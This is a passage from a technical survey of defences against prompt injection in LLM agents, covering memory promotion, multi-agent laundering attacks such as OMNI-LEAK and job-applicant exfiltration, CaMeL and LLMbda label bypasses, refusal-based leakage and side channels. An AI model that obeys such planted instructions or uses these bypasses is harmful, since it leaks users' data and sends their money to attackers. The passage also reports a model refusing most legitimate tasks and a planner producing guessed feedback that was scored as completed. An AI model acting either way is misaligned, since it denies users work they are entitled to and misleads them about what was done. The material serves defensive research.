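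In a live test on six AgentDojo banking pairs, with the agent deliberately set up to trust tool results, all six attacks succeeded without protection and none succeeded with MemLineage. Replacing arguments raised the number of completed tasks from two to four. However, the test used the benchmark's own correct answers in place of the trusted bill. A real system would need an independent source such as the bank's records, and Alice may not have one for a new supplier.

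Keeping the sources apart is simpler where possible. If the agent stores Alice's spending limit and the supplier's price as separate items, each keeps its own label. The agent can still write a combined summary for Alice without using it to justify later actions.

### From stored text to trusted memory

Some outside information has to affect later plans if an agent is to be useful. Memory promotion moves a piece of it from an untrusted area to one that planning may use. A full procedure would have five steps:

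1. Store the raw item with its source and label.
2. Have the quarantined model extract a value of a declared type.
3. Validate the value with ordinary code.
4. Obtain endorsement if the intended use requires it.
5. Write the value to the trusted area, with its source, permitted use and expiry date.

The raw item stays in the untrusted area, so a person can check it later. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe a design that comes close to this procedure. A model may write to a candidate store, but the agent never loads that store automatically. A candidate *c* moves to trusted memory only if it meets every condition in this rule:

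Promote(*c*) = Schema(*c*) ∧ SourceAllowed(*c*) ∧ ScopeAllowed(*c*) ∧ Auth(*c*) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(*c*) ≤ T_max

The symbol ∧ means "and". The entry must fit an approved format, come from a permitted source and apply only where it is allowed to. Auth is the authority the entry would have over later actions, and TTL is how long it would last. Each has a maximum. The rule rejects free-form instructions, commands, and changes to permissions or policies. When the agent loads trusted memory, the program shows the model the approved fields in a fixed form, never the raw text.

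The systems cover different parts of the procedure:

| Step | What existing systems do |
|---|---|
| Store with source and label | SPA and MemLineage both do this |
| Extract a typed value | SPA's quarantined model must return a declared format |
| Validate | SPA checks the format; Zha and Wang also check source, scope, authority and lifetime |
| Endorse | SPA has no mechanism; Zha and Wang's rule has no separate step for it |
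| Write to a trusted area | Zha and Wang do this; SPA keeps the original label |

APPA and Prudentia can ask someone to approve a call or endorse a value, but they do so during a task. Combining this human review with a typed memory store is still a proposal.

Zha and Wang report that their complete defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated without stopping ordinary work. They tested it on one agent framework and give no task-completion figures. The promotion gate in that test also searched for known injection patterns, a check that the rule above doesn't include, so the result doesn't show how effective the types are alone.

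### A delivery date and a preference

Suppose a supplier emails Alice that her order will arrive on 14 October. The program stores the email as untrusted, and the quarantined model extracts a date. Ordinary code checks that the date is real, that it falls within the next 90 days, and that the email came from the supplier named in the order. The program can then save "Order 4417, expected delivery: 14 October" and delete that record after the delivery.

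An attacker who controls the email can choose one of about 90 dates, which conveys less than seven bits. They can't add a sentence, because the wording around the date comes from a template. A later planner can therefore read the entry without reading anything the attacker wrote.

The date may still be false. Kravchenko and colleagues make the same point about typed answers in APPA. Alice might let the agent create a reminder from the supplier's date without asking her, but require confirmation before it books a day off work or releases a payment. The promotion should cover only the permitted use, so that a date trusted for a reminder isn't also trusted for everything else.

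Suppose the agent reads a web page and saves from it the "preference" that Alice likes payments to go through without confirmation. The entry fits a `preference` field of type "text", but so would any other sentence. A shorter length limit would exclude long instructions but not this one. Labelling the text a preference increases the risk, because the agent consults preferences to decide how to act.

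A fixed list of choices helps with some preferences. If the seat field accepts only "aisle" or "window", an attacker can at most get Alice the wrong seat. But a yes-or-no field for skipping payment confirmation would still be dangerous, because one of its two values removes a safeguard.

For preferences that need free text, the agent could accept only what Alice writes herself, or show her the exact sentence and its source before saving it. It could also leave the text in the untrusted area, where the quarantined model can use it to sort restaurants but the planner never sees it. Zha and Wang acknowledge that typed promotion makes memory less expressive. An assistant that can't learn a subtle preference from past emails will probably seem less helpful, even if it is safer.

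### Correction and deletion

A stored value can become wrong without any attack. Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it, and point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. The agent therefore needs to know whether an entry still holds, as well as where it came from.

*MoM* (2026) proposes keeping the current state separate from the history of sources, and changing the state only through defined operations. If the supplier moves Alice's delivery to 16 October, the program can make that the current date and keep the earlier one in the history. The new date should go through the same checks as the first. Otherwise, an attacker who couldn't add an entry might be able to change one with a false correction. An email shouldn't replace a date that Alice entered herself, and her endorsement of the old date shouldn't carry over to the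 new one.

MemLineage records a deletion as a new entry in a permanent log. The log holds a cryptographic fingerprint of the deleted item, which proves that the item existed without storing its text. This stops an attacker from removing evidence unnoticed.

Deleting a poisoned document doesn't remove the notes an agent has already made from it. The links in MemLineage could help a program find those notes, but only if the agent recorded the links when it saved each note. The program also has to keep the notes' labels after the document is gone. If it recalculated them from the remaining sources, a note with no surviving source could become trusted under MemLineage's default rule. SPA avoids this particular problem by storing a finished label with every item.

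## Passing work from one agent to another

Data can lose its label when one agent asks another for help within a single task, just as a saved note can between sessions. In a common design, an orchestrator agent splits up the user's request and delegates the parts to specialised agents, such as one for databases and one for email. Each specialised agent treats the orchestrator as its user, and designs such as CaMeL trust what the user writes.

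### Attacks that travel between agents

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested an orchestrator with two helpers, a database agent and a notification agent that sends emails. Access control let only privileged users query a table of social security numbers. The attacker, who lacked that privilege, planted text in a public table. When a privileged user's harmless question led the database agent to that text, the agent could fetch the private numbers and return them with a request to email them out. The orchestrator then passed that request to the notification agent.

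Four of the five models leaked data at least once. GPT-4.1 mini, the most vulnerable, did so about once in every four to nine attacked queries, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did in this set-up. But when Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the helpers, data leaked about once in every six to 16 queries. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the stronger one never received the suspicious wording. These models all date from 2025, but newer ones could have the same problem if a developer pairs an orchestrator that resists attacks with cheaper, weaker helpers. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) had reported that attacks on the coordination between agents can succeed against models that resist earlier attacks.

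The security company AppOmni found a similar weakness in a commercial product, ServiceNow's Now Assist. An attack could make a harmless-looking agent recruit more powerful agents, which then changed some records and emailed out the contents of others. AppOmni's researcher told The Hacker News (2025) that this was expected behaviour under certain default settings, not a bug. AppOmni sells a monitoring tool for such agents, so it has an interest in publicising the problem.

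Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether running every agent in such a system as a separate CaMeL agent would be enough. This should stop the OMNI-LEAK attack, because the database agent's planner writes its query without reading the public table, so text planted there can't add a query for the private one. The researchers saw no leaks in five trials, but that is very few for an attack that often fails even without protection. The design is therefore better evidence than the test result.

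### The job applicants

The same researchers then built an attack that works even though every agent is a CaMeL agent. The user asks the system to send Julie a Slack message summarising all the job applicants. The applicant database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. GPT-5.2 does both the planning and the reading in all three agents, and no policies are enabled.

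| Agent | What its planner reads | What its planner doesn't see | What its program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request | The applicant data and the summary | Requests the data, has the quarantined model summarise it, and asks the notification agent to send the summary |
| Database agent | A request for the applicant data | The query's result | Runs one query |
| Notification agent | A request that contains the summary and the planted instruction | Nothing relevant | Sends the summary to Julie and also emails it to the attacker |

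The attack does not change the first two programs. The orchestrator's program holds the summary in a variable that its planner never reads, but it inserts the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it. The notification agent receives that whole sentence as its user request, so its planner treats the planted instruction as something its user wants and adds an email to the plan.

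Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next.

Policies at the notification agent might not have stopped the email either. The attacker's address appears in what looks like the user's request, so a rule requiring a trusted recipient would accept it. If the developer also treats user requests as public, the private applicant data would lose its restrictions in the same step. The orchestrator is the last agent with the correct labels, so the check has to happen there, before it sends the request.

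### Why separate guarantees don't add up

The paper also gives a general argument. It considers systems arranged as a tree, in which every agent except the top one has a single parent that calls it like a tool. Control-flow integrity now has to hold for the whole system, so the tool calls of all the agents together must follow a plan made from trusted input. The argument makes two assumptions about what agents can do, and counts helper agents as tools:

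- For every tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
- For any two of its tools, or the same tool used twice, some request makes the agent call the first and then call the second with arguments that depend on the first result.

The claim is that any system of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if at least one tool returns untrusted data, even when each agent has control-flow integrity by itself.

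To see why, take the agent with the untrusted tool. There is at least one other agent in the tree, so this agent must have a child or a parent:

1. If it has a child, some request makes it call the untrusted tool and then send the child a request that depends on the result. The child plans from that request, so untrusted data can affect the child's plan.
2. If it has a parent, the parent can ask it to call the untrusted tool and return the result. Some request then makes the parent call the same agent again, with a request that depends on the first answer. Untrusted data can now affect the agent's second plan.

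The assumptions are mild, since an agent that couldn't use one result in its next step would be of little value. The conclusion is only that some user request creates an opening, not that every request does or that an attacker would succeed. An orchestrator that only collects its helpers' reports and shows them to the user never gives one helper's text to another. A planner might also read a planted instruction and ignore it.

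*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that individually safe agents can form unsafe systems. Its examples include agents that secretly collude, which is a different problem from an honest agent passing on untrusted text.

### One channel for instructions, another for data

The researchers' repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts. The message contains trusted instructions that the receiving planner can read. The variables contain data that it can't. In the job-applicant task, the orchestrator's last call would look like this:

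```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the value of 'summary' to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The notification agent's planner reads only the message and writes a program that sends the summary to Julie. When the program runs, it fetches the summary with the `get_variable` tool, and the planted instruction stays inside the Slack message as text. Julie still receives whatever the attacker got into the summary, but the agent sends no email.

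The orchestrator's instructions tell it to put anything derived from a tool result in the variables, but a model might not comply. CaMeL's interpreter therefore enforces two additional rules:

- The message can't depend on any tool output. If a program tries to insert a tool result into it, the interpreter refuses the call.
- Each variable keeps its sources and permitted readers when it passes to another agent.

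The first rule is enough to restore control-flow integrity. Each agent's plan depends only on the message it receives, and each message comes from a plan that the attacker couldn't write. Starting from the user's request, replacing every call to a helper with that helper's own plan would give a single plan for the whole system. Branch steering is still possible, because untrusted data can determine which of the orchestrator's prepared messages is sent.

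The second rule supports policies by letting the notification agent check who may read the applicant data even though another agent fetched it. The experiments ran without policies, so they don't test this part of the design.

These guarantees depend on the interpreter tracking every value correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter inherits a gap from CaMeL, which can miss a dependency when an untrusted condition determines whether a program changes a variable. A message built that way could be treated as trusted. The fault that Garby and colleagues found in how CaMeL handles text inserted into fixed strings would be especially serious here, because the orchestrator passed on the planted instruction by inserting it into such a string.

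In ELBA, by Zhou and colleagues, sub-agents read untrusted text themselves. While Multi-CaMeL protects the sub-agent's plan, ELBA limits the damage from a bad one. Its type checker holds each sub-agent to its parent's policy or a stricter one, so the handover can't give the sub-agent permissions that its parent lacked.

### Nine attacks in 4,745

To test the repair, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, a multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark. It keeps the original user tasks and attacker goals, but divides each suite's tools among two to four specialised agents and adds an orchestrator whose only tools are those agents. The Workspace suite, for example, has separate agents for email, calendar and files. An attack that starts on a web page may therefore have to pass through the orchestrator to reach an agent that can send messages.

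Dividing the tools didn't make the legitimate tasks harder overall. The paper reports that average completion rose by 0.7 points, but its scores for the individual models average about 68% on both benchmarks.

Each model faced 949 attacks in each configuration:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
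| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success rate | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from protecting each agent separately. The remaining 0.2% is about nine of 4,745 runs, all of them cases of boundary laundering with the two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attacks succeeded against multi-CaMeL.

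Nine runs show that the problem can arise without a specially built example. They give little indication of how often it would arise with a determined attacker, because AgentDojo's stock attacks weren't written to survive a handover between agents. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, but the researchers warn against treating that as general immunity. Claude Fable 5's low rate is also hard to interpret, because the model refused 52 of the 97 legitimate tasks even without an attack.

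In one of the successful attacks, the user asked the system to send two people feedback on their websites over Slack. The orchestrator, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, pasted the whole text of each page into its request to the Slack agent. The pages contained an instruction to send someone else a link, and the Slack agent's planner added that message to its program.

The paper shows the same user task under multi-CaMeL, with a different attacker goal. The attack failed and both people received feedback, but the orchestrator's planner had written that feedback, including praise for one site's clean design, into its program before any agent opened the websites. The paper describes the task as completed, which suggests that a completion score can fail to distinguish useful feedback from a polite guess.

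### The cost of the second channel

Multi-CaMeL also makes some legitimate tasks fail, in addition to the larger number that CaMeL itself prevents. These are the changes in the share of tasks completed when the researchers replaced separate CaMeL agents with multi-CaMeL, in percentage points:

| Model | AssetOpsBench (112 tasks) | MultiAgentDojo (97 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
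| GPT-5.5 | −2.6 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −16.1 | −13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −4.5 | −15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +6.3 | −6.2 |
| Average | −3.2 | −8.7 |

The paper emphasises the 3.2-point average loss on AssetOpsBench and calls it modest. That is fair for the two strongest models on that benchmark, which lost less than a point on average. But GPT-4.1 lost far more, and a gain for Flash-Lite that is probably noise partly offsets that loss in the average. The paper notes that the confidence intervals for the two designs overlap for every model, but overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, and GPT-4.1's drop is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. On MultiAgentDojo, every model completed fewer tasks.

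The extra work of handling hidden values probably explains some of the penalty. In the run that produced the generic feedback, the Slack agent called the quarantined model three times just to extract a name, an email address and a message from its variables. The first rule is also strict, covering every tool output, including ones the developer trusts. An orchestrator therefore can't quote one helper's answer in its instructions to another, even if the answer is only today's date.

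### Agents outside the tree

The guarantee covers only trees of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues think the guarantee could extend to an agent with several parents if each new parent started a fresh conversation with it. If the agent kept its history, text from one parent's task could reach the planner during another's.

Other arrangements are harder, such as agents writing to a shared memory, leaving messages in a queue or talking as equals, with no parent whose request counts as trusted. There may then be no single point where an interpreter can separate instructions from data. The researchers propose the general principle that passing information to another agent should never make the information more trusted by default, but they haven't built or proved a version of it for these systems.

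Multi-CaMeL also assumes that every agent runs on an interpreter the developer controls. When agents belong to different companies, the receiver must decide whether to believe the sender's labels. *PCM* (2026) points out that neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, lets the receiver independently check a claim about what the sender did. A dishonest or hijacked agent could therefore label a stranger's text as its user's instruction.

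Authenticating the sender doesn't solve this, because a verified sender can still pass on unsafe content. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) adds that the receiving agent may no longer have the verified source when it needs to apply a policy. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), which evaluates the risks of agent protocols, treats this as a separate class of failure that includes cases where the receiving software turns remote data into a trusted fact, a permission or an argument for a tool call.

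*DelegateGuard* (2026) assumes that a delegated agent may choose its own labels, and that any agent that has read tool output, memory or a message may be working for an attacker. It relies on permission tokens tied to the purpose of the delegated work. Withdrawing a token must also withdraw the permissions passed on from it, or a delegated agent waiting in a queue might start work after the user has cancelled the task.

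## What can be proved and what still gets through

Even with control-flow integrity, which multi-CaMeL restores, an agent can follow a plan made entirely from trusted input and still leak a secret or pay the wrong person. Researchers have also proved two properties that deal with data. FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which stops an agent from copying secrets to outsiders. LLMbda, a programming language for agents, guarantees a form of noninterference, meaning that changing secret or untrusted input doesn't change what a given observer sees.

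### Three guarantees for one program

Suppose Alice asks her agent to email an outside adviser if her savings are above $50,000. The planner writes:

```
account = read_account("savings")
if account.balance > 50000:
    send_email("adviser@example.com", "Please call me")
```

The account record contains the balance, which is private, and payment descriptions, which strangers can write. We assume that private data must not affect what outsiders receive, and that untrusted data must not affect what the agent sends.

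Control-flow integrity requires the agent to stay within this plan. The agent can send the email or not, but a planted payment description can't add another call. The property doesn't restrict values, so a plan that emailed the balance itself would also satisfy it.

Explicit secrecy compares runs that take the same path through the program. Let *g* be the effect of one path on stored data, and let *d*₁ =_L *d*₂ mean that two sets of data look the same to an outsider. The condition that Costa and colleagues use is:

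if *d*₁ =_L *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂)

Alice's program satisfies the condition because, on the path that sends the email, the adviser receives the same three words whether the balance is $60,000 or $90,000. The adviser still learns that the balance is above $50,000, because the email arrived. Information that leaks through a program's control flow is called an implicit flow.

Noninterference compares runs that take different paths too. The adviser gets an email if the balance is $60,000 and none if it is $40,000, so the program violates it. Here is how the three guarantees treat some variations:

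| What happens | Control-flow integrity | Explicit secrecy | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser always gets "Please call me" | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| The adviser gets it only if the balance is above $50,000 | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| The adviser gets the balance | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| A planted description makes the agent email "Hello" to a stranger | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |

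Explicit secrecy permits the email to a stranger because "Hello" contains no secret. FIDES relies on its trust rule to stop that call. Branch steering, in which untrusted data determines which of the plan's existing paths runs, satisfies control-flow integrity but violates noninterference.

Noninterference also forbids what Alice asked for, unless she declassifies the answer. Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive because once an agent had called any tool that might read a secret, it could hardly use a tool with effects that outsiders can see. They chose explicit secrecy as a practical compromise, one also used in older systems such as TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for smartphones.

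The compromise is reasonable when an agent makes a few choices that depend on secrets, but it offers much less protection when a program makes many. For example, an agent could test a private number one binary digit at a time and send a fixed word for each result. The recipient could then reconstruct the number, even though the agent never copied it. The proof for FIDES also assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same input, whereas models usually sample their replies.

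### The branch a program doesn't take

CaMeL's strict mode would block Alice's email, because the email depends directly on a private condition. Garby and colleagues show how a program can get around this check by storing the result first. Adapted to Alice's account, their example looks like this:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if account.balance > 50000:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
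    send_email("adviser@example.com", "Please call me")
```

CaMeL tags a variable as private when the program changes it inside a branch with a private condition. If the program skips that branch, CaMeL leaves the variable's tag as it was. The two possible runs go as follows:

| After the first two conditions | Balance above $50,000 | Balance of $50,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| `tmp` | False, tagged private | True, tagged public |
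| `rich` | True, tagged public | False, tagged public |
| Is the email sent? | Yes | No |

In both runs, `rich` reveals whether the balance is above $50,000 but its tag is public, so the final check passes. Garby and colleagues trace the example to a 1974 paper by J. S. Fenton. Denning later rewrote the example as conventional code.

An honest planner has little reason to write this program, and an attacker who controls only the data can't write it. But a simpler version is ordinary code. A plan might set `found` to False, change it to True if a private record matches, and send an email if `found` is still False. By the same reasoning, if no record matches, `found` keeps its public tag and the email goes out.

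A standard remedy is to stop any run that tries to change a public variable inside a branch with a private condition. Alice's program would then stop at `tmp = False`. LLMbda applies this rule to conversations with a model. In one example, a program tells the model that *x* is false, then, if a secret is true, tells it that *x* is true, and finally asks for *x*. If the secret is true, LLMbda stops the run at the second message, because that message's presence in a public conversation would reveal the secret.

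The rule still lets a little information through. Alice's program stops early if she has more than $50,000 and finishes if she doesn't, so anyone who can see whether it finished learns which is true. Most information-flow systems allow a leak of this size because preventing it would require proving that programs always finish.

### What repeated refusals reveal

One yes-or-no answer about a secret may not matter, but a system that retries after each refusal can reveal the whole secret. Suppose a policy refuses a program only if Alice's balance is above $500,000. Whoever sees the outcome can try again with a threshold of $250,000 or $750,000, and keep halving the range. Twenty attempts are enough to find any whole-dollar balance up to a million.

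Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's design allows this. The interpreter tracks private data within each attempt, but the loop that starts a new attempt is ordinary Python outside the interpreter. A planner that had worked out the balance from a series of refusals could write it into the next program as plain text, and CaMeL would treat it as public. The planner would have to search for the secret deliberately, which an honest one wouldn't do. Capping the number of attempts would limit how much a planner could learn.

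Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, tests its programs on invented data instead. Its planner writes a program and runs it on a mock bank account, where tools that would change something do nothing and every file contains the same placeholder text. If the program fails, the planner can safely read the error because it can't depend on Alice's real data. The planner then writes a final version, which runs once on the real account.

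In LLMbda, a policy refusal ends the run, so the program can't catch the refusal and continue. Someone could still recreate the leak by restarting the whole program from outside after each refusal.

### How LLMbda works

LLMbda is a version of the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs are built from functions. Garby and colleagues added operations for talking to a model and for handling labels:

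| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| `@e` | Adds a prompt to the conversation, gets a reply and runs the reply as code |
| `fork e` | Runs *e* in a copy of the conversation, then restores the original |
| `clear` | Empties the conversation |
| `l : e` | Adds the label *l* to a value |
| `assert l e` | Stops the run unless the value's label may flow to *l* |
| `endorse l e` | Gives a value the trust level in *l* but keeps its restrictions on readers |

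Every value has a label, and the conversation's label is the join of the labels on everything the program has sent to the model. The interpreter also keeps a running label for the decisions that led to the current step. Anything computed inside a branch gets at least the label of the branch's condition, so a tool that requires trusted arguments rejects a call that untrusted data triggered.

The same rule covers code that the model writes. If a conversation contains untrusted text, the code in the reply and everything it computes are labelled untrusted, so the interpreter doesn't have to recognise malicious code.

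LLMbda programs can express the Dual LLM pattern, which is not a fixed part of the architecture. A program creates a quarantined model by forking the conversation, clearing the copy and sending a prompt there. The untrusted text never enters the main conversation, and the answer comes back labelled as untrusted.

### Endorsement as a visible step

Suppose an agent has to acknowledge an email with a reply whose subject is a category, such as "billing" or "general". The quarantined model picks the category from the untrusted email, so the category is untrusted too, and a mail tool that requires a trusted subject would reject it. Before calling the tool, the program can endorse the category, marking it as trusted, in an explicit step that a reviewer can find.

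The program should also check that the category is on a fixed list, but only after endorsing it. If the check comes first, its condition depends on an untrusted value, so the whole branch becomes untrusted and an endorsement inside it has no effect. The program therefore endorses a copy, checks the copy against the list, and uses it only if it matches. Otherwise it keeps the untrusted original, which the mail tool will reject.

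This behaviour also limits attackers. When untrusted data causes code to run, the results stay untrusted no matter how many endorsements the attacker puts in that code. The protection fails if the program endorses the attacker's text before using it to generate code. Garby and colleagues suggest marking each endorsed value and refusing to endorse anything that carries the mark, but they haven't yet formally defined what this achieves.

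### The theorem

The main theorem compares two starting points that look the same to an observer at level *m* and may differ in anything the observer can't see. *C* stands for a conversation and *e* for a program, and ∼ₘ means "looks the same at level *m*". The theorem is:

if *C*₀ ∼ₘ *C*₁ and *e*₀ ∼ₘ *e*₁, then ⟦*pc* ⊢ *C*₀, *e*₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦*pc* ⊢ *C*₁, *e*₁⟧ₘ

The brackets stand for the probabilities of everything the observer might see at the end, and *pc* is the running label. The theorem has to compare probabilities, not single results, because models sample their replies. The symbol ⌣ means that the two sets of probabilities are compatible, which requires a third set, ω, that gives every outcome at least as much probability as either of them does and totals no more than 100%.

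Suppose a program sends one of two emails, and a policy check sometimes stops it:

| Outcome | If the secret is "yes" | If the secret is "no" | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Email B | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| No result | 20% | 0% | 0% |

These are compatible, because the only difference is that some runs in the first case didn't finish. If the probability of each email in the first case had been 50%, ω would have needed at least 60% for A and 50% for B. That adds up to 110%, so the theorem rules out such a program. When a program always finishes, each email's probability must be the same in both cases.

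To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs that replaces each computation the observer can't see with an empty value. They show that this version gives every outcome at least as much probability as the real one and gives the same results for both starting points. Its probabilities also total at most 100%, so it can serve as ω.

If a program uses endorsement, a narrower theorem applies, covering observers who can see data of any trust level but only some of the secrets. Under this theorem, an attacker can't use endorsement to obtain secrets, whatever untrusted input they supply. Untrusted data can still affect trusted actions, because endorsement is meant to allow that.

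### What the proof assumes and what Lean checks

The theorem guarantees that LLMbda passes labels on correctly. Developers still have to label the sources correctly and put suitable checks on the tools.

The proof also assumes that all data sources are inside the program. In Randori, for example, the bank account is a record that the tools read and update. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would include exchanges with outside systems. The observer in the theorem sees final results and conversations but not how long a run took.

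Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean and proved that it produces outcomes with the probabilities given by the language's definition. The proof therefore covers the program that actually calls the model, whereas in many verified systems the software people run differs from the design that was proved. They believe this is the first agent software with a proof that covers the running program.

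The proofs don't cover every part of the system. They treat the code that sends a request over the network as an unknown function that returns text. The result about the interpreter assumes that each reply is an independent sample that depends only on the conversation so far, which wouldn't hold for a service that kept hidden state from earlier calls. The Python code that connects Randori to AgentDojo is also unverified.

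### Two successful attacks in 1,296 runs

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking suite with GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. They ran each model three times on all 144 pairs of user task and attack, for a total of 1,296 runs. Two attacks succeeded, both against GPT-5.2.

The total number of runs overstates how thoroughly the label checks were tested. In 873 of the runs, the plan alone should have stopped the attack. The other 423 are a better test and include both successful attacks, but they repeat only 47 different pairs. Even for the two models with no failures, Garby and colleagues estimate only that the true rate of resistance is probably above 92.4%.

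Both successful attacks came from the same pair of user task and injection. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's planner can include endorsements in its program, and here it endorsed the payment details from the file, so the agent paid the attacker.

The attack is consistent with the theorem. Once a program endorses data, the theorem protects only secrets, and the attack didn't depend on leaking any. The planner treated the file as trusted before reading it because the user had asked the agent to follow it, and the program then ran as the planner had written it.

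Without the endorsement, Randori's payment tool should refuse the recipient from the file, which would also block payment of a genuine bill. Garby and colleagues state that omitting the endorsement blocks the attack, although their published results without endorsement cover only the other two models.

The stricter forms of endorsement wouldn't solve the problem either. The rule against endorsing a value twice would have allowed the payment, because the planner endorsed the details only once. A fixed list of permitted values would have stopped it, but would also block a legitimate new bill whose account number isn't on the list. The user has let the file's contents determine the payment, and no label can show whether those contents are trustworthy.

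Garby and colleagues argue that four separate systems have run into the same limit, but the evidence is a little weaker than that because it consists of two different failures. In the first, CaMeL and Randori paid an attacker named in a document. In the second, agents using CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT repeated planted text from a hotel review, which AgentDojo counted as a successful attack.

### False summaries

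A summary can be false even when every check passes, as with Dan's email in the FIDES example. No secret leaks, and the agent makes only the calls its user wanted. Costa and colleagues permit this because they allow untrusted text in message bodies and treat replies to the user as having no consequences of their own.

How much altered text matters depends on what the reader does next. In tests with policies on, 14 attacks on the variable-passing agent in AgentDojo's travel suite met the benchmark's criteria for success. Costa and colleagues discounted all 14, and one of their grounds for discounting runs was that an attack had changed only the text. But a user who books a hotel because of a planted recommendation would probably consider the attack successful.

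Costa and colleagues suggest requiring trusted arguments as well as a trusted call, which would stop the agent from sending any summary of an untrusted email. They didn't test how well the agent would work under that rule. Tallam and Miller propose scanning each reply for instructions, suspicious links and contradictions with the task, but don't report testing this on an agent. A scan of the reply alone couldn't detect anything the summary had left out.

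### Wrong values that the policy allows

A false value can also get through if no rule forbids it. Randori's tool for sending money requires a trusted recipient, but its tool for scheduling a payment requires only a trusted amount, so a scheduled payment with a false recipient would pass. Garby and colleagues deliberately simplified the policies for a first version. LLMbda enforces the policies exactly as written, and the theorem assumes that the developer chose the right rules.

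One tested remedy is to take the value from an independent source, as MemLineage did in its small banking trial, but this works only when such a source exists.

### Persuading the user

An attacker who can't get past the policy can try to persuade the person who can override it. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF with a line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. The agent includes the line in its summary, and the user may take it for a genuine request. If the user then tells the agent to forward the file, the system treats both the instruction and the address as trusted input.

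CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's messages as trustworthy, and systems that require approval rely on the user to answer correctly. Labels can't help once a person has relayed the attacker's words. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where an address came from, which might help a user who doesn't already have approval fatigue, but they didn't test this on people.

Tallam and Miller also propose screening the user's first message for suspicious links and phrases. This might catch text the user pasted from an attacker's page, but it is less likely to catch a request the user has retyped in their own words.

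### Hostile tool descriptions

Peters-Gill and colleagues use a definition of control-flow integrity that allows tool descriptions to shape the plan. If a hostile server's tool description includes an instruction to copy every file to that server, a plan that does so still satisfies this definition. FIDES also treats tool descriptions as trusted.

Policies would still apply to the calls in such a plan. Garby and colleagues point out that even a fully compromised planner can't get past the checks in a trusted set of tools, as long as it can't use endorsement. But if the hostile server supplies the tool as well as the description, the tool's checks can't be trusted either. The agent would then have to check the data before sending it out.

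A developer could label the tool description itself as untrusted. In LLMbda, any plan the model wrote after reading it would then be untrusted too and unable to make consequential calls, which would be safe but of little use. SPA can instead hide tool descriptions from the planner, but the agent then failed to complete most tasks.

### Loops, errors and timing

Agents can also reveal secrets through side channels, such as the number of requests they make or how long they take. Tallam and Miller describe a program that fetches the same web page once for every unit of a secret number. Each request is harmless on its own, but the website's owner can learn the number by counting them. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition also reveals one bit of information about the secret.

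Explicit secrecy permits both, because the secret affects only which path the program takes. Noninterference rules out both, but only inside the program it tracks. In LLMbda, each request in such a loop would carry the secret's label, and a tool that accepts only public data would reject it. An error message handled by ordinary code outside the interpreter has no such protection, as CaMeL's retries show.

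Leaks through timing are harder to rule out. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets from their model, and LLMbda's theorem doesn't cover timing either. CaMeL's interpreter has no clock, but an outsider can still time the gap between two emails.

Tallam and Miller suggest capping the number of times a loop can repeat, or replacing the repetitions with a single combined request. They would have tools return errors as ordinary values, so that the program handles success and failure in the same way. They would also pad sensitive operations to a constant length of time, as cryptographic software does. They don't test any of these measures on an agent. Padding looks likely to slow an agent down a lot, because a model's reply time varies with the length of its answer, and every reply would have to take as long as the slowest.

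## What the restrictions cost in completed tasks, computation and setup

Even basic restrictions stop agents from finishing some legitimate tasks. Published estimates of the loss range from about 6 percentage points to half of all completed tasks. Much of that range comes from the researchers' choice of comparison. Some left the security policies off, and others applied the same policies to the baseline agent.

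### Reported gains and losses

The FIDES figures below come from Costa and colleagues. The CaMeL figures for AssetOpsBench and MultiAgentDojo come from the October 2026 tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL and their own agent, Randori, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on all 97 AgentDojo tasks. None of these runs included an attack.

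| System and model | Benchmark | Policies | Compared with | Tasks completed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
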